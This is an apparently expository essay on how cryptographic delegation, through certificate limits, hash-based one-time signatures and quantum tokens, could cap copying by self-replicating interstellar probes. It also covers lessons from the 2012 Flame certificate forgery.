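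Revocation would suffer most, because better protocols cannot shorten light's travel time. The race that produced the Oxford-led study's negative averages could still help against copies that have to travel. A revocation sent at the speed of light covers 10 light-years in 10 years, while a probe flying at 12 percent of that speed, like Freitas's, needs 83. If someone noticed the theft as the unauthorized copy left, the revocation would reach the next star 73 years before the copy. That lead would shrink to about five weeks against a probe at 99 percent of the speed of light, and to nothing against a stolen key sent ahead by radio.

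Smailes and colleagues suggest testing "optimistic" protocols in future work. These accept a certificate provisionally and undo the results if it later proves invalid. A satellite might be able to undo some results by discarding data, but a factory can't take back a probe that left decades ago, so a probe's verifier has to check the certificate correctly before the copy starts.

Expiry dates would also work poorly over interstellar distances. Satellite certificates may last one to three years, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful. A three-year certificate sent from the origin would expire before it reached even the nearest star. The origin could issue certificates that last for centuries, but then stolen keys would also work for centuries. Certificates can be short-lived only if something nearby can renew them, which requires a local issuing key.

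The JPL and Boeing revocation bulletins have serial numbers, so a node that misses one can see the gap and ask for it again. Between stars, the replacement could take decades to arrive, and a captor who blocked all further bulletins would leave no gap in the numbers. Yasmin and colleagues recommend setting a maximum age for revocation news and deciding in advance what to do when it gets too old. A probe would have to either halt all copying whenever news from home stopped arriving or keep trusting keys that might have been stolen long before.

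In the JPL and Boeing scheme, a human operator decides when to revoke a key. At another star, software would have to make that decision or wait for the origin to make it. Software that could revoke keys by itself could respond to a theft within hours, but a captor who controlled it could also revoke the keys of uncompromised probes.

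## Certificates that pass authority from one machine to another

Once Probe A holds a signing key, the origin can still restrict its use by writing limits into A's certificate. Engineers have worked on such limits since the 1990s, because people often want one machine to act for them and to hand part of the job to other machines. Two of their designs, SPKI and grid proxy certificates, are close enough to the way A certifies B to show which limits would still hold if someone captured A.

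*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) explains the reasoning behind Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), an experimental Internet design that never came into wide use. An SPKI certificate links a key directly to a permission. Most certificates of the time linked a key to a name, so the recipient still had to look up what the named person was allowed to do.

In one of their examples, a firewall guards a network of US Defense Department computers. If it worked from names, it would need a huge list of people and permissions, plus rules about who could edit each part. With SPKI, it stores only the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary signs certificates for subordinates, who sign certificates for theirs, until an enlisted man receives one that lets him use a single service but not delegate that access. The firewall then needs so little memory that it could be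 a sealed box small enough to hold in one hand. A probe's verifier works on the same principle, starting with only the root public key.

An SPKI certificate has five parts: the issuer's key (I), the key that receives the permission (S), a yes or no on whether its holder may delegate (D), the permission itself (P), and the dates between which it is valid (V). A verifier merges two certificates into one like this:

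(I₁, S₁, D₁, P₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, P₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, P₁ ∩ P₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

The symbol ∩ stands for what the two have in common. The rule applies only if S₁ and I₂ are the same key and D₁ is yes. Suppose the root key's certificate for A allows copies in sectors 1 to 5 until the year 9000, and A's certificate for B allows sectors 4 to 8 until 12000. The merged certificate runs from the root key to B and allows sectors 4 and 5 until 9000. A can't give B more authority than A has, whatever it writes into B's certificate.

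### Yes-or-no, or a number

The group that designed SPKI disagreed about how to control delegation. Some members wanted no control at all. They argued that someone who may use a permission but not delegate it can still lend out the private key, or set up a service that signs whatever the intended delegate sends. They believed a ban on delegation would therefore achieve nothing and might teach people to be careless with their keys.

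Another camp wanted a yes-or-no setting for whether a permission could be passed on. For example, the US Commerce Department might let manufacturers declare their own encryption software fit for export. If it wanted a legal agreement with each manufacturer, it would not want any of them to pass that right on. Others wanted each certificate to contain a depth limit, a number restricting how many steps a permission could be passed from its source.

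The group chose a yes-or-no control on delegation, although its original design had used a number to limit depth. Ellison and colleagues explain that nobody could predict the right depth, because a user can always need one more level, such as a temporary key for a laptop. They add that a depth limit leaves the width of the tree uncontrolled, so it only loosely restricts the spread of a permission. In response to those who wanted no control, they assumed that people would value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would keep the keys from being copied. They conceded that this would not stop a signing service, though the lack of a network connection might.

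A yes-or-no permission to delegate is too blunt for probes. A probe could only make copies that never license others, or start a line that may continue forever. An origin that fears runaway copying might accept a numeric limit on the line's length, even one that turns out too low, because a line that ends early is a smaller problem for it than one that never ends. But such a limit doesn't restrict how many copies each probe can license, and this objection is at least as serious for probes as for office computers.

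### A computing job that signs for an absent user

In the 1990s, research institutions began linking their computers into "grids", on which a single job might run across many machines for hours. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, Welch and colleagues, 2004) turned the grids' method of delegation into an Internet standard. In its example, an engineer called Steve wants a file transfer service to move large files between company computers while he is offline. The service has to log in to each storage machine on his behalf, but his private key is on a smartcard.

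The service gets its authority in four steps.

1. It generates its own key pair and keeps the private half.
2. It sends Steve's computer a request that contains the public half, over a connection that protects against impostors and tampering.
3. Steve's computer checks the request and signs a proxy certificate for the new key, with whatever limits Steve wants.
4. The service receives the certificate. It can now act for Steve within those limits and, if they allow it, issue further proxy certificates to the storage machines in the same way.

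A and B would follow the same procedure, which never transfers a private key. Tuecke and colleagues contrast this method with Kerberos, an older login system in which a central server takes part in every delegation. Steve's computer and the service need no third party, so the method can be used at a star where no one else is available.

A proxy certificate can limit its dates, the actions it permits and its depth, which is the number of further levels of proxy certificates that can be issued below it. A depth limit of zero allows none, and leaving the limit out allows any number. When the service contacts a storage machine, the machine first checks Steve's ordinary certificate and then works down the chain, checking the signature, dates and names at each link. Each new name must be the issuer's name with one part added, so Steve's proxy might be Steve/17 and the next one Steve/17/4. The machine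 also counts down the remaining levels, lowers the count whenever a certificate sets a smaller limit, and rejects the chain if it has more levels than the count allows. It must also refuse the request if it doesn't recognize one of the restrictions.

One use of the depth limit is close to licensing a copy. A service that starts computing jobs can require a proxy certificate for each one. If Steve's certificate for a job has a depth limit of zero, a thief who steals that job's key can't use it to start more jobs on such a service.

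Tuecke and colleagues expected thefts because grid computers often protected these keys with only file permissions. A stolen proxy key doesn't expose Steve's own key, and it works only for the permitted actions and until the certificate expires. Their standard doesn't define a way to revoke a proxy certificate, so short lifetimes are the main protection. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for AI programs that delegate tasks to one another, instead has the verifier check every link for revocation each time, without relying on earlier results. Neither approach suits a probe, because its certificates have to last for centuries and news from home is old when it arrives.

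### How many copies a depth limit permits

Suppose A's certificate has a depth limit of 10 and every probe makes two copies. There are 2 probes in the first generation after A, 4 in the second and 1,024 in the tenth, which makes 2,046 altogether. A limit of d permits 2^(d+1) − 2 copies, so a limit of 36 permits about 137 billion, or roughly one per star in the Galaxy. (Ellery's population formula grows faster because its machines go on copying in every generation, whereas these stop after two.)

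*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008) sets the rules for the certificates that identify websites, and its depth limit does not count the last certificate in the chain. A limit of 10 therefore permits an eleventh generation and 4,094 copies. An engineer who assumed that the limit included the last certificate would make the fleet twice as large as intended.

A much larger error comes from assuming that each key signs only twice. With three copies per probe, a limit of 10 steps from A permits 88,572 copies instead of 2,046, and a limit of 36 permits 225 quadrillion. If A's key signs for a million direct copies and every other key signs for only two, a limit of 10 permits 1.02 billion copies. Even a limit of 1 would allow A's million direct copies, because each is one step from A.

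The depth limit also restricts how far the probes can go, so it is hard to set. With hops of 10 light-years, 36 generations produce enough copies for the whole Galaxy but reach only 360 light-years from home, leaving most of it unvisited. Covering 50,000 light-years in such hops takes 5,000 generations, and a limit of 5,000 permits a number of copies that is 1,506 digits long. The origin could keep the limit at 36 if the hops averaged about 1,400 light-years. Otherwise, a limit high enough for exploration is too high to control the population.

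Replacing worn-out equipment makes the choice harder still. A factory that runs for 5,000 years may need several new signing modules, and if the old module certifies the new one, each replacement uses up a level. The rules for web certificates avoid this by not counting towards the depth limit any certificate that an authority issues to itself, with the same name as issuer and recipient, to introduce a new key.

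That exemption would be dangerous on a probe. Anyone with A's private key could certify a thousand machines under the name A, and each of those could certify a thousand more under that name, without using up a level. Proxy certificates don't have this weakness, because each one's name must be longer than its issuer's. A probe's verifier should likewise count every certificate. The origin would then have to add spare levels for replacement modules, and each spare level doubles the number of copies the limit permits.

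### Limits on place

A web certificate can restrict an authority to certifying certain names, such as any address under example.com except those in an excluded branch. An origin could name regions of space in the same nested way, so that sector 5 contains 5.2, which contains 5.2.7. If A's certificate covered only 5.2, a verifier would reject any copy that A certified for 5.3.

Here, too, a probe should not copy the web rules exactly. On the web, a name limit applies only to certificates that contain the relevant kind of name, so a certificate without one passes. A probe's verifier would have to reject any certificate that doesn't name a place. That place should be where the new probe may operate, not just where A built it, because an honest probe that meets a stranger can compare the permitted region with its own position but can't tell where the stranger came from.

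A limit on region can restrain the number of copies better than a limit on depth can. If A's region contains 2,000 stars and the honest probes at each star accept only one newcomer certified by A's line, a thief gains very little there from a million extra signatures. This works only if honest probes reach the stars first.

### Limits on time

Both standards require every certificate in a chain to be valid at the moment of checking. This matters little for a job that lasts one night, but A's certificate would have to outlast its whole line of descendants. Freitas's REPRO needs about 83 years for a hop of 10 light-years and 1,000 years to build its first copy, so ten generations take about 10,800 years. If A's certificate lasted that long, a key stolen from A could stay useful for just as long. The web format can't express such a date, because its years have four digits. For certificates with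 no planned expiry, it uses the last second of the year 9999.

The origin could give A's certificate a shorter lifetime if verifiers checked each certificate as of the date when its holder used it to sign the next one. Cooper et al. allow software to check a chain as of a past date, but the signer supplies that date. A thief with A's expired key could sign a new certificate and date it a thousand years earlier, and an honest verifier would accept it.

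Expiry depends on the verifier's clock as well. The issuer's signature protects the dates in the certificate, but not the current time that the verifier checks them against. If a captor sets a verifier's clock back 500 years, the verifier will accept a certificate that expired 400 years ago. Stealing the transfer service's key from Steve's grid gives the thief no control over the storage machines' clocks, but a probe's captor may control everything on board, including the clock.

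On the Internet, a verifier can avoid relying on its own clock. In SPKI, it can send a fresh random number to an authority, which returns the number in a signed answer to prove that the answer is new. At a thousand light-years from home, this exchange would take two thousand years. A probe would instead need a clock that nobody could set back, inside a sealed component with its own power supply.

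Even a clock that nobody has tampered with would need correcting, because moving clocks run slow. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a probe's clock would record about 1.4 years on a 10-light-year trip that takes 10.1 years by the origin's calendar. The correction is always forwards, so the component could accept only forward changes. A captor who moved the clock forwards would only make certificates expire sooner. The remaining danger is that a captor could stop the clock, perhaps by cutting its power, and restart it centuries later.

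### Limits in the certificate and limits in the module

A's certificate contains the depth, region and expiry limits and is signed with the root key. Someone who extracts A's private key can't change these limits without the root key. The limit of two copies lacks this protection because it depends on the counter in A's signing module.

The origin could write "two copies" into A's certificate, but this wouldn't help a verifier that sees only one licence at a time. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a system for delegation between AI programs, has the same problem with spending. Each AIP credential has a spending ceiling and a depth limit, which is three by default. In tests, the verifier blocked all 100 attempts to delegate beyond the depth limit. But the spending ceiling applies to each credential separately, so a program with a budget of 500 cents could give ten helpers 100 cents each, and every credential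 would pass. Prakash leaves the running total to the software that hosts the programs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also assigns running totals to shared infrastructure, which checks them before every action. Probes at one star might share a ledger like that, but between stars it would be as out of date as a register of used permits.

Numbering the copies doesn't solve the problem either. If A's certificate allowed only copies 1 and 2, a verifier would refuse copy 3, but a thief could sign for a million different machines and call each of them copy 1. (With some kinds of key, the mathematics itself limits how many signatures are safe.)

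Fidelity, meaning whether the copy matches the approved design, can be checked partly from files and partly by inspection. An SPKI certificate can refer to a file by its digest, so A's certificate, like a permit signed in advance, could let a verifier check a copy's files. Workmanship has to be inspected on site, and the signature then attests to that inspection. AIP has three grades of evidence for finished work: a program's own report, a countersignature from whoever assigned the task, and a statement from an outside party. If A alone inspects B, the result is only A's report on its own work, which is worthless once someone has extracted A's key. A signature from another probe at the same star would still be some evidence, unless the captor had taken that probe too.

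| Limit | Where it is enforced | What enforcement needs | What is left after someone extracts A's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | By whoever checks the certificates | A verifier that counts every certificate | No chain can be longer, but the thief can sign any number of direct copies |
| Region | By whoever checks the certificates | A verifier that knows where it is | Honest probes outside the region still refuse the copies |
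| Expiry | By whoever checks the certificates | A clock that the holder can't set back or stop | Verifiers with good clocks refuse the key after A's certificate expires |
| Number of copies | Inside A's signing module | A counter that nobody can reset | Nothing |
| Fidelity | Files by the verifier, workmanship at the site | An approved digest and an honest inspection | The check on files, but no assurance about the machine |

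Tuecke and colleagues stress that only the machine receiving a request can enforce a proxy certificate's restrictions. Steve's storage machines can do this because they hold the files the thief wants. But a captor controls a captured probe's verifier, so the limits in its certificate take effect only when the probe's copies meet honest probes. Those probes must also apply the limits correctly, which real verifiers have sometimes failed to do.

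A depth limit is weaker than its place in the table suggests. Suppose A's certificate has a limit of 1, so that A may make copies but the copies may not certify anything. If one of those copies, B, obtains A's private key, it can sign for C as though it were A, and C's certificates will look like those of a direct copy of A. C can do the same for D with the same key, and the line could continue for a hundred generations without any chain growing longer than one step. The SPKI camp that wanted no control over delegation raised this objection. A certificate holder that is willing and able to share its key can get around any ban on delegation.

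Many website owners use content delivery networks, companies that serve web pages from computers close to the reader. These companies need to prove that they are acting for the site, so owners commonly give them the site's certificate and its private key, as Thompson, Sadeghi Jahromi and Abdou describe in *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025). In 2014, the delivery company Cloudflare proposed keeping the key on a separate server that signs on request. The SPKI camp had predicted both methods, lending the key and running a signing service. Newer methods give the delivery company its own key. Delegated credentials, for example, last seven days by default, and Thompson and colleagues propose certificates that also limit the depth of delegation and the parts of a site that a company may serve.

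On a probe, the certificate's depth limit relies on the module to keep the key inside. As long as the key stays there, B has to request every signature from A's module, which can count the requests. At 10 light-years, the round trip for each request would take 20 years, unless B had collected its signatures before it left. If the key gets out, the depth limit still restricts the number of certificates in a chain, but not the number of generations that a captor can build.

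Region and expiry limits still restrict a thief who has the key. The region can also shrink with every copy. If each probe gives each of its two copies half its region, a tenth-generation key covers only about a thousandth of the stars that A's key covers, so a captor would gain far more from a probe from an early generation.

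## Keys that can sign only a fixed number of times

An ordinary private key can sign any number of times, so only the counter in A's signing module stops A from licensing more than two copies. Hash-based signatures come closer to building the limit into the key itself. Each private key consists of many small keys that can each safely sign only once, and a probe that has used them all has no unused keys left to sign with.

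*Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets the US government's rules for two such schemes, LMS and XMSS. It is meant for devices that run for decades and whose signature scheme would be impractical to replace once they are in use. A probe fits that description fairly well, though it may have to run for much longer. Both schemes need only a secure hash function, which turns a message into a digest and can't feasibly be reversed. Cryptographers expect good hash functions to withstand the quantum computers that would break RSA.

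### One key, one signature

Suppose a signer wants to sign a single digit from 0 to 3. It picks a secret number and hashes it three times in a row. The third result is the public key. To sign the digit 2, the signer releases the second result. Anyone can check this signature by hashing it once more to get the public key, but nobody can work backwards from the signature to one for 1 or 0.

Anyone can run the hash function forwards, so someone who has the signature for 2 can compute the signature for 3. To prevent such forgeries, the signer also signs a checksum that goes down whenever a digit of the message goes up. A forger who raises a digit would also need to sign a lower checksum, which would require running the hash function backwards.

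For a two-digit message, the signer subtracts each digit from 3, adds the two results, and writes the total as two base-4 digits. Each of the four digits, two from the message and two from the total, has its own secret number.

| Message | Checksum | Digits to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 3, 0, 0, 3 |
| 03 | 3 | 0, 3, 0, 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 1, 2, 0, 3 |

If the signer uses the same four secrets for the first two messages, a forger can combine the two signatures. In each position, the forger takes the signature value for the lower of the two digits, which gives 0, 0, 0, 3, and hashes it forwards where necessary to sign 12, a message the signer never approved. Neither signature alone would have helped the forger.

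A full-strength signature covers 64 digits from 0 to 15, plus three checksum digits. A forger has to search for a message whose digest fits, but Cooper and colleagues warn that two signatures from one key make that search feasible.

### A thousand keys under one root

Listing a thousand one-time public keys would make A's certificate very long, so LMS and XMSS replace the list with a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described in 1979. With eight keys, the signer hashes each public key, then hashes the results in pairs to get four numbers, then two, then one. The certificate needs to contain only this last number, called the root. To use the third key, the signer sends it with three hashes: one for the fourth key, one for the first pair, and one for the other half of the tree. The verifier combines them step by step and checks that the result matches the root.

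A tree of height 10 has 1,024 one-time keys. Nobody can add another without changing the root, so a verifier will never accept a 1,025th key. An LMS signature from such a tree can be as small as 1,452 bytes at full strength, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA. In Ellery's magnetic core memory, a chain of 24 certificates would fill about 290 litres instead of 700.

One tree can also certify others. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, an organization needs at most 10,000 signatures and worries that a module might fail. One module makes a main tree and ten subtrees of height 10. A second module makes ten more subtrees, and the main tree signs the roots of all twenty. Either module can then supply all 10,000 signatures alone. However, the two together can sign 20,480 times, so an origin that sends spare modules has to count their signatures as part of the allowance.

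Once the main tree has signed the last subtree, the organization no longer needs it. Before launch, an origin could likewise certify a fixed number of modules and then destroy the main tree, which would permanently fix the fleet's total number of signatures and leave no main key to steal. NIST's tallest single tree has height 25, or about 34 million keys, so roughly 3,000 modules could license a copy for each of 100 billion stars. Each probe would pass some of its sealed modules to its offspring. A module can only be in one place, so the limit would hold unless someone opened one.

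The drawbacks are that only 3,000 probes could sign at any one time, and that the modules would have to last for the whole expansion. *Hash-Based Signatures* (Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives the expected life of such modules as 5 to 10 years, whereas Freitas estimates that exploring the Galaxy would take ten million years.

### New trees and shared trees

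If modules from home can't last, B needs a signing key that the fleet can make or pass on at a distant star.

B could make a new tree, and A could use one of its 1,024 keys to certify its root. A would have 1,023 keys left and B would have 1,024 new ones. If every probe did this, A could have about a thousand children, a million grandchildren and a billion great-grandchildren, and the fourth generation would outnumber the stars in the Galaxy. With 32 keys per probe, the smallest tree that NIST approves, the eighth generation would outnumber them. Each probe's limit no longer depends only on a counter, but the fleet's total still multiplies with each generation, as it does under a depth limit.

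The existing standards allow too few levels of trees for this. Multi-level LMS allows at most eight, and the XMSS equivalent allows at most twelve. Wiggers and colleagues consider and reject letting trees certify further trees indefinitely. One objection is that the time needed to check a signature would vary, which matters for a chip that has to start in milliseconds but hardly matters for a probe. They also object that one tree would sign both routine messages and new trees, although signing a new tree calls for much stricter checks. This second objection is serious for probes, because a certificate for a new tree could lead to billions of copies, whereas a licence for a copy that will never reproduce is a small risk.

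Alternatively, A could give B some of its own unused keys. The origin would first build one tree and divide it into sectors, each with its own random secret. Wiggers and colleagues describe this method for sharing a key among several devices. All the sectors share a root, so a verifier can use it to check signatures from any sector. Someone who steals one sector's secret learns nothing about the others. A tree with a key for every star would need a height of 37, which gives 137 billion keys. With 1,024 keys in each sector, the secrets would take up 4.3 gigabytes, and the hashes connecting the sectors to the root would take up about twice that.

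The total number of keys stays the same however the probes divide them. This solves the main problem with depth limits. A line of probes could run for 5,000 generations, and the fleet would still stop at 137 billion copies. But keys on a lost probe are lost too, and a probe that takes too few keys into a rich region has to stop copying early.

The total holds only if A deletes its copies of the keys it sends to B. Wiggers and colleagues require this deletion, but B can't confirm that it has happened. If A has 1,024 keys, sends 512 to B and secretly keeps copies of those 512, the two probes can sign 1,536 licences between them. The duplicate signatures would not show which probe had cheated, because both sign with the same secrets.

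### Two licences from one key

Anyone who extracts A's one-time keys can cheat in the same way. The thief uses key 7 to license one copy at star X and a different copy at star Y. Both licences lead to the right root, and a verifier that has only one of them will accept it. By using all 1,024 keys at each of a million stars, the thief could license about a billion copies. The tree limits the number of keys, but someone still has to keep an honest record of which have been used.

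The duplicates do leave evidence. Every signature includes the number of its one-time key, so, as Wiggers and colleagues point out, a verifier that holds all of a signer's signatures can easily spot a repeat. Between stars, that record would be out of date, just as a register of used permits would be. But two different licences signed with key 7 are enough to prove that something has gone wrong with A's tree. Any probe could check the proof and stop trusting A without waiting for the origin. A captor could not use this method to discredit an honest probe, because it would need two signatures from a key that the probe had used only once.

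Reusing key 7 also does harm that reusing an ordinary private key would not. Once both licences are public, a stranger who has never captured a probe can try to forge key 7's signature on a third message. If A's tree is allowed to certify other trees, a successful forgery could certify the stranger's own tree and give it a thousand valid keys. Even the warning about A would contain the two signatures the stranger needs. But if the sender broadcasts the warning in all directions, it will reach every star no later than any forgery made from it.

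Reuse can also happen by accident. A module might sign with key 7, lose power before it records the fact, and use key 7 again when it restarts. Cooper and colleagues therefore require a module to save the next key's number before it releases a signature, so that a crash wastes a key instead of repeating one. Copying is harder to guard against. If an operator duplicates a virtual machine (a whole computer running as software), both copies may hold the same unused keys. If a self-replicating probe's factory reproduced the signing module's memory along with everything else, every offspring would start with its parent's keys, so the module has to be the one part of the probe that the factory cannot duplicate exactly.

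It would help to tie each key to a star, so that key 12 could license copies only at star 12. A local register could then catch repeats, as it could with permits that each name a star, unless a captor controlled the whole system. Unlike those permits, the licence could include B's public key, because A would sign it after B existed. Wiggers and colleagues describe a similar scheme for software makers, who could reserve one key for each version number.

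### The ban on exporting keys

NIST's 2020 rules forbid copying one-time keys. The keys must stay inside the hardware module that made them, which may not export them even in encrypted form. A fleet that followed these rules could use new key trees or hand over sealed modules, but one probe could not send another a share of its keys.

Companies objected because they need to keep signing when a module breaks. A car or satellite may need signed software updates for 20 years or more, two to four times as long as the module is likely to last. In *Update on SP 800-208*, Moody (2024) told NIST's public mailing list that the agency planned to allow export with safeguards. People who replied disagreed about what the safeguards should be. Sebastien Riou of the security company PQShield suggested separating the secret from the counter. Operators could back up the secret like any other key, and several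 machines would protect the counter, which isn't secret. Simo Sorce of Red Hat thought this would make reuse more likely. He preferred to give each module its own range of key numbers and accept the loss of that range if the module failed.

Sorce and others also asked why anyone needed these schemes when NIST had already approved SLH-DSA, a hash-based signature that requires no record of used keys. Riou answered that LMS signatures are faster and simpler to check on small devices, and another participant pointed out that US rules for national security systems do not allow SLH-DSA.

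SLH-DSA would not help an origin count copies. Moody's *Call for comments* (2026) introduces smaller versions with a strict limit of 2^24 signatures, or about 17 million, but NIST (2026) leaves users to enforce the limit themselves. A verifier can't enforce it, because the signatures have no key numbers that run out.

The export ban was still causing problems in 2026. In February, the review history of the IETF's *Hash-based Signatures* shows, Deb Cooley, one of the reviewers who voted on the guide, called such schemes "useless without a way to backup/transfer a key/state". In April, the announcement of the ICMC conference talk *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026) acknowledged that the 2020 limits had made the signatures "much less practical to use". NIST's project page, *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*, confirms that a revision will allow export, but NIST does not appear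 to have published a draft, so the ban remains in force.

The IETF's guide, published in September 2026, is advisory and cannot change NIST's rules. It includes a backup method in which a module makes extra subtrees, has the main tree sign them, exports their secrets to storage and deletes its own copies. Operators would load these secrets only after losing the main tree and every working subtree.

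That is sensible for a car maker with a guarded vault, but a captor would want the secrets stored on a probe. The guide also discusses dividing the keys by date, which suits a probe better. If a module has 1,024 keys and may use 128 in each of eight periods, a spare with the same secrets can safely take over at the start of the next period, even if nobody knows how many keys the first module used. But both modules would need clocks that nobody can set back, and a captor who held both could still sign twice with each key.

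### Tokens that nobody can copy

All of these schemes can fail because anyone who can read a private key can copy it. But no physical process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem), and measuring the state usually destroys it. In 2016, Shalev Ben-David and Or Sattath used these facts to design a quantum token that can sign only once.

A small version of the token has four quantum bits. The issuer secretly chooses a list of strings, such as 0000, 1001, 0101 and 1100, and prepares the token as an equal superposition of them, so measuring it gives one of the four at random. A second list contains every string that has 1s in the same position as each string on the first list an even number of times. Here, the second list is 0000, 0010, 1101 and 1111.

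To sign a 0, the holder measures the token and gets a string from the first list. To sign a 1, the holder first applies a standard quantum operation that changes the token into a superposition of the second list, then measures it. Either measurement destroys the superposition, so the holder can no longer get a string from the other list. The string 0000 is on both lists and doesn't count, but a real token has hundreds of quantum bits, so the chance of drawing all zeros is negligible. To sign a longer message, the holder uses a separate token for each bit of the digest.

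*Obfuscation of Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Circuits* (2023) uses a definition in which only the signing key is quantum. The signature is an ordinary string of bits, so probes can send licences by radio and a verifier needs no quantum equipment. *Quantum Prudent Contracts with Applications to Bitcoin* (2022) repeats Ben-David and Sattath's standard for security with many tokens, which requires that someone with 100 tokens cannot sign 101 different messages.

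A token is like a permit that the holder can fill in later but nobody can duplicate. The origin could load tokens into the first probes, and A could use one to sign a licence naming B's new public key. A captor who took A apart would get the remaining tokens and could use them to license any copies it liked, but could use each token only once. This would improve on a sealed module, because the limit would hold even if someone opened the hardware.

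However, anyone who knows the secret lists can make more tokens, and *A Note on Publicly Verifiable Quantum Money with Low Quantum Computational Resources* (2025) points out that nothing in such tokens stops the issuer from doing so. This is not a problem if the origin issues the tokens, but if A issued B's tokens, anyone who captured A could make as many as they wanted.

One-shot signatures, which Amos and colleagues proposed in 2020, remove the need for a trusted issuer. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) describes them as tokens that anyone can generate. Each has its own public identifier, and even its creator can't sign two messages under the same identifier. B could generate a token when it first powers up, and A could certify its identifier as B's public key. Any other tokens B made would be useless without certificates.

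*Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024), a review of the field, lists "budget" signatures, which limit the holder to a fixed amount of signing, among the possible uses. A fleet could use them to share an allowance of copies. Suppose A's certificate allows its token 1,000 copies. A signs one message that licenses B, assigns 400 further copies to B's token, and assigns the remaining 599 to a new token of its own. A verifier checks that the numbers add up to no more than 1,000. A can't secretly keep B's share, because that would require signing a second message with the same token. The total stays fixed for any number of generations, and no one has to trust A's records.

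### What the proofs assume

These schemes need more than the no-cloning theorem to be secure. A verifier must be able to test whether a string is on one of the secret lists, but anyone who learned the lists could forge signatures. Ben-David and Sattath's proof assumes a black box that performs this test and reveals nothing else. Since no such box exists, the issuer would have to publish a program that performs the test but is too scrambled for anyone to extract the lists.

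Amos and colleagues relied on a similar black box for one-shot signatures, and other researchers later found a serious error in their proof. In 2025, Omri Shmueli and Mark Zhandry gave the first construction with a sound proof and no black box. Their proof assumes that a problem involving systems of slightly inaccurate equations is hard even for quantum computers, which is close to the assumption behind ML-DSA. It also assumes that a strong kind of program scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. If two programs always give the same answers and one of them is scrambled, nobody should be able to tell which one it was. The scrambling methods known at the time were far too slow for practical use.

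One-shot signatures also need a large quantum computer that can correct its own errors, according to *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution*. Every probe that signs would have to build one or bring one from home.

### Keeping a token alive between stars

*Practical quantum tokens* (2026) notes that conventional tokens need a quantum memory. The quantum state of A's token would have to last until the factory had finished a copy, and B's would have to survive the flight too. In 2015, a group led from the Australian National University measured a coherence time (roughly how long a quantum state lasts) of six hours for atomic nuclei in a cold crystal. That was exceptionally long, but the experiment did not store anything as complicated as a token. REPRO's 10-light-year hop takes 83 years, about 120,000 times as long. Even at 99 percent of the speed of light, when the trip takes only 1.4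 years by the probe's clock, the memory would have to last about 2,000 times as long as the six hours measured.

A computer that continually corrects its errors could in principle preserve a state for much longer, and a probe would need such a computer for one-shot signatures anyway. The computer would have to run without a break throughout the trip between stars, and then for the centuries a design like REPRO needs to build its first copy.

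One-shot signatures could also work with a short-lived memory. Every hour, B could generate a new token and use the old one to sign a message transferring its whole allowance to the new one. No state would have to last much more than an hour, and B still could not spend the allowance twice. An 83-year flight would add about 730,000 links to the certificate chain, which would take a lot of work to check but little space to store. The transfers would have to be extremely reliable, because B loses its allowance if a token decays before it can sign. If one transfer in a million failed, about half the probes would arrive unable to license anything.

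## Delegated certificates that signed more than was intended

Capping the number of signatures doesn't restrict what each one can permit. The limits in the certificate do, but only if the issuer includes them and every verifier checks them. In 2012, 2015 and 2023, software companies found that keys or certificates meant for a narrow job could sign for a much wider one. Their published accounts show which limit failed in each case.

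### Software licences that could sign as Microsoft

Flame was a spying program that mainly infected computers in the Middle East. Kaspersky Lab, the Hungarian laboratory CrySyS and Iran's computer emergency team announced its discovery on 28 May 2012, according to CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. Schneier (2012) noted in *Flame* that it was at least two years old by then. He thought its controllers had kept it from spreading automatically so that they could choose their targets and avoid detection for longer.

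Parts of the Flame malware carried signatures that led back to Microsoft's root key, so Windows treated them as Microsoft's own software. The attackers got their certificate from a Microsoft licensing service, so they didn't need to steal a Microsoft key. Companies whose staff used a server remotely had to activate licences for it, and the service answered each request with a certificate. Microsoft intended these certificates only for verifying licence servers (Microsoft, 2012), but they contained no list of permitted uses. The slide presentation *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* explains that they therefore inherited the permissions of the issuing authority, which included signing software.

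According to Reavey's *Security Advisory 2718704* (2012), Windows' automatic update program trusted any package signed with a Microsoft certificate. An attacker who could intercept a computer's connection to Microsoft could therefore deliver spyware as an update.

Newer computers had some protection because each licensing certificate included a field marked "critical", and software that doesn't understand such a field must reject the certificate. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) says that Windows Vista and later versions rejected it, while older versions could be attacked without any forgery. To get past the newer versions, the attackers prepared two certificates with the same digest, one that the licensing service would sign and one that lacked the critical field. Since a signature covers only the digest, Microsoft's signature on the first certificate was also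 valid for the second. This was possible because the service still used MD5, an outdated hash function. Researchers had publicly demonstrated a similar forgery in December 2008.

The forged certificate was valid from 19 February 2010 to 19 February 2012, so it expired three months before anyone announced finding Flame. Microsoft withdrew trust from the entire licensing branch on 3 June, six days after the announcement.

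A fleet of probes would also need certificates for routine jobs, such as proving that a status report came from B. If a certificate doesn't list its uses, and a verifier takes the omission as permission for everything the issuer may do, B's reporting key could license copies. A verifier should therefore refuse any use that a certificate doesn't name. Microsoft also moved its new licensing certificates to a separate root that Windows doesn't trust. A probe could likewise store two root public keys, one for messages and one for copying, so that an error in a message certificate couldn't authorize a copy.

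The difference between old and new versions of Windows would be harder to avoid in a fleet whose probes left home centuries apart. If the origin invents a new kind of limit, older probes won't recognize it. They can ignore the limit, which leaves it with no effect on anyone dealing with them, or they can reject every certificate that contains it, including those of honest copies. An origin that fears runaway copying should prefer rejection. Old probes would also keep accepting old hash functions. Microsoft's service was still using MD5 about 14 months after the public demonstration, although Microsoft could have changed it at any time, and an origin would need far longer to update its distant probes.

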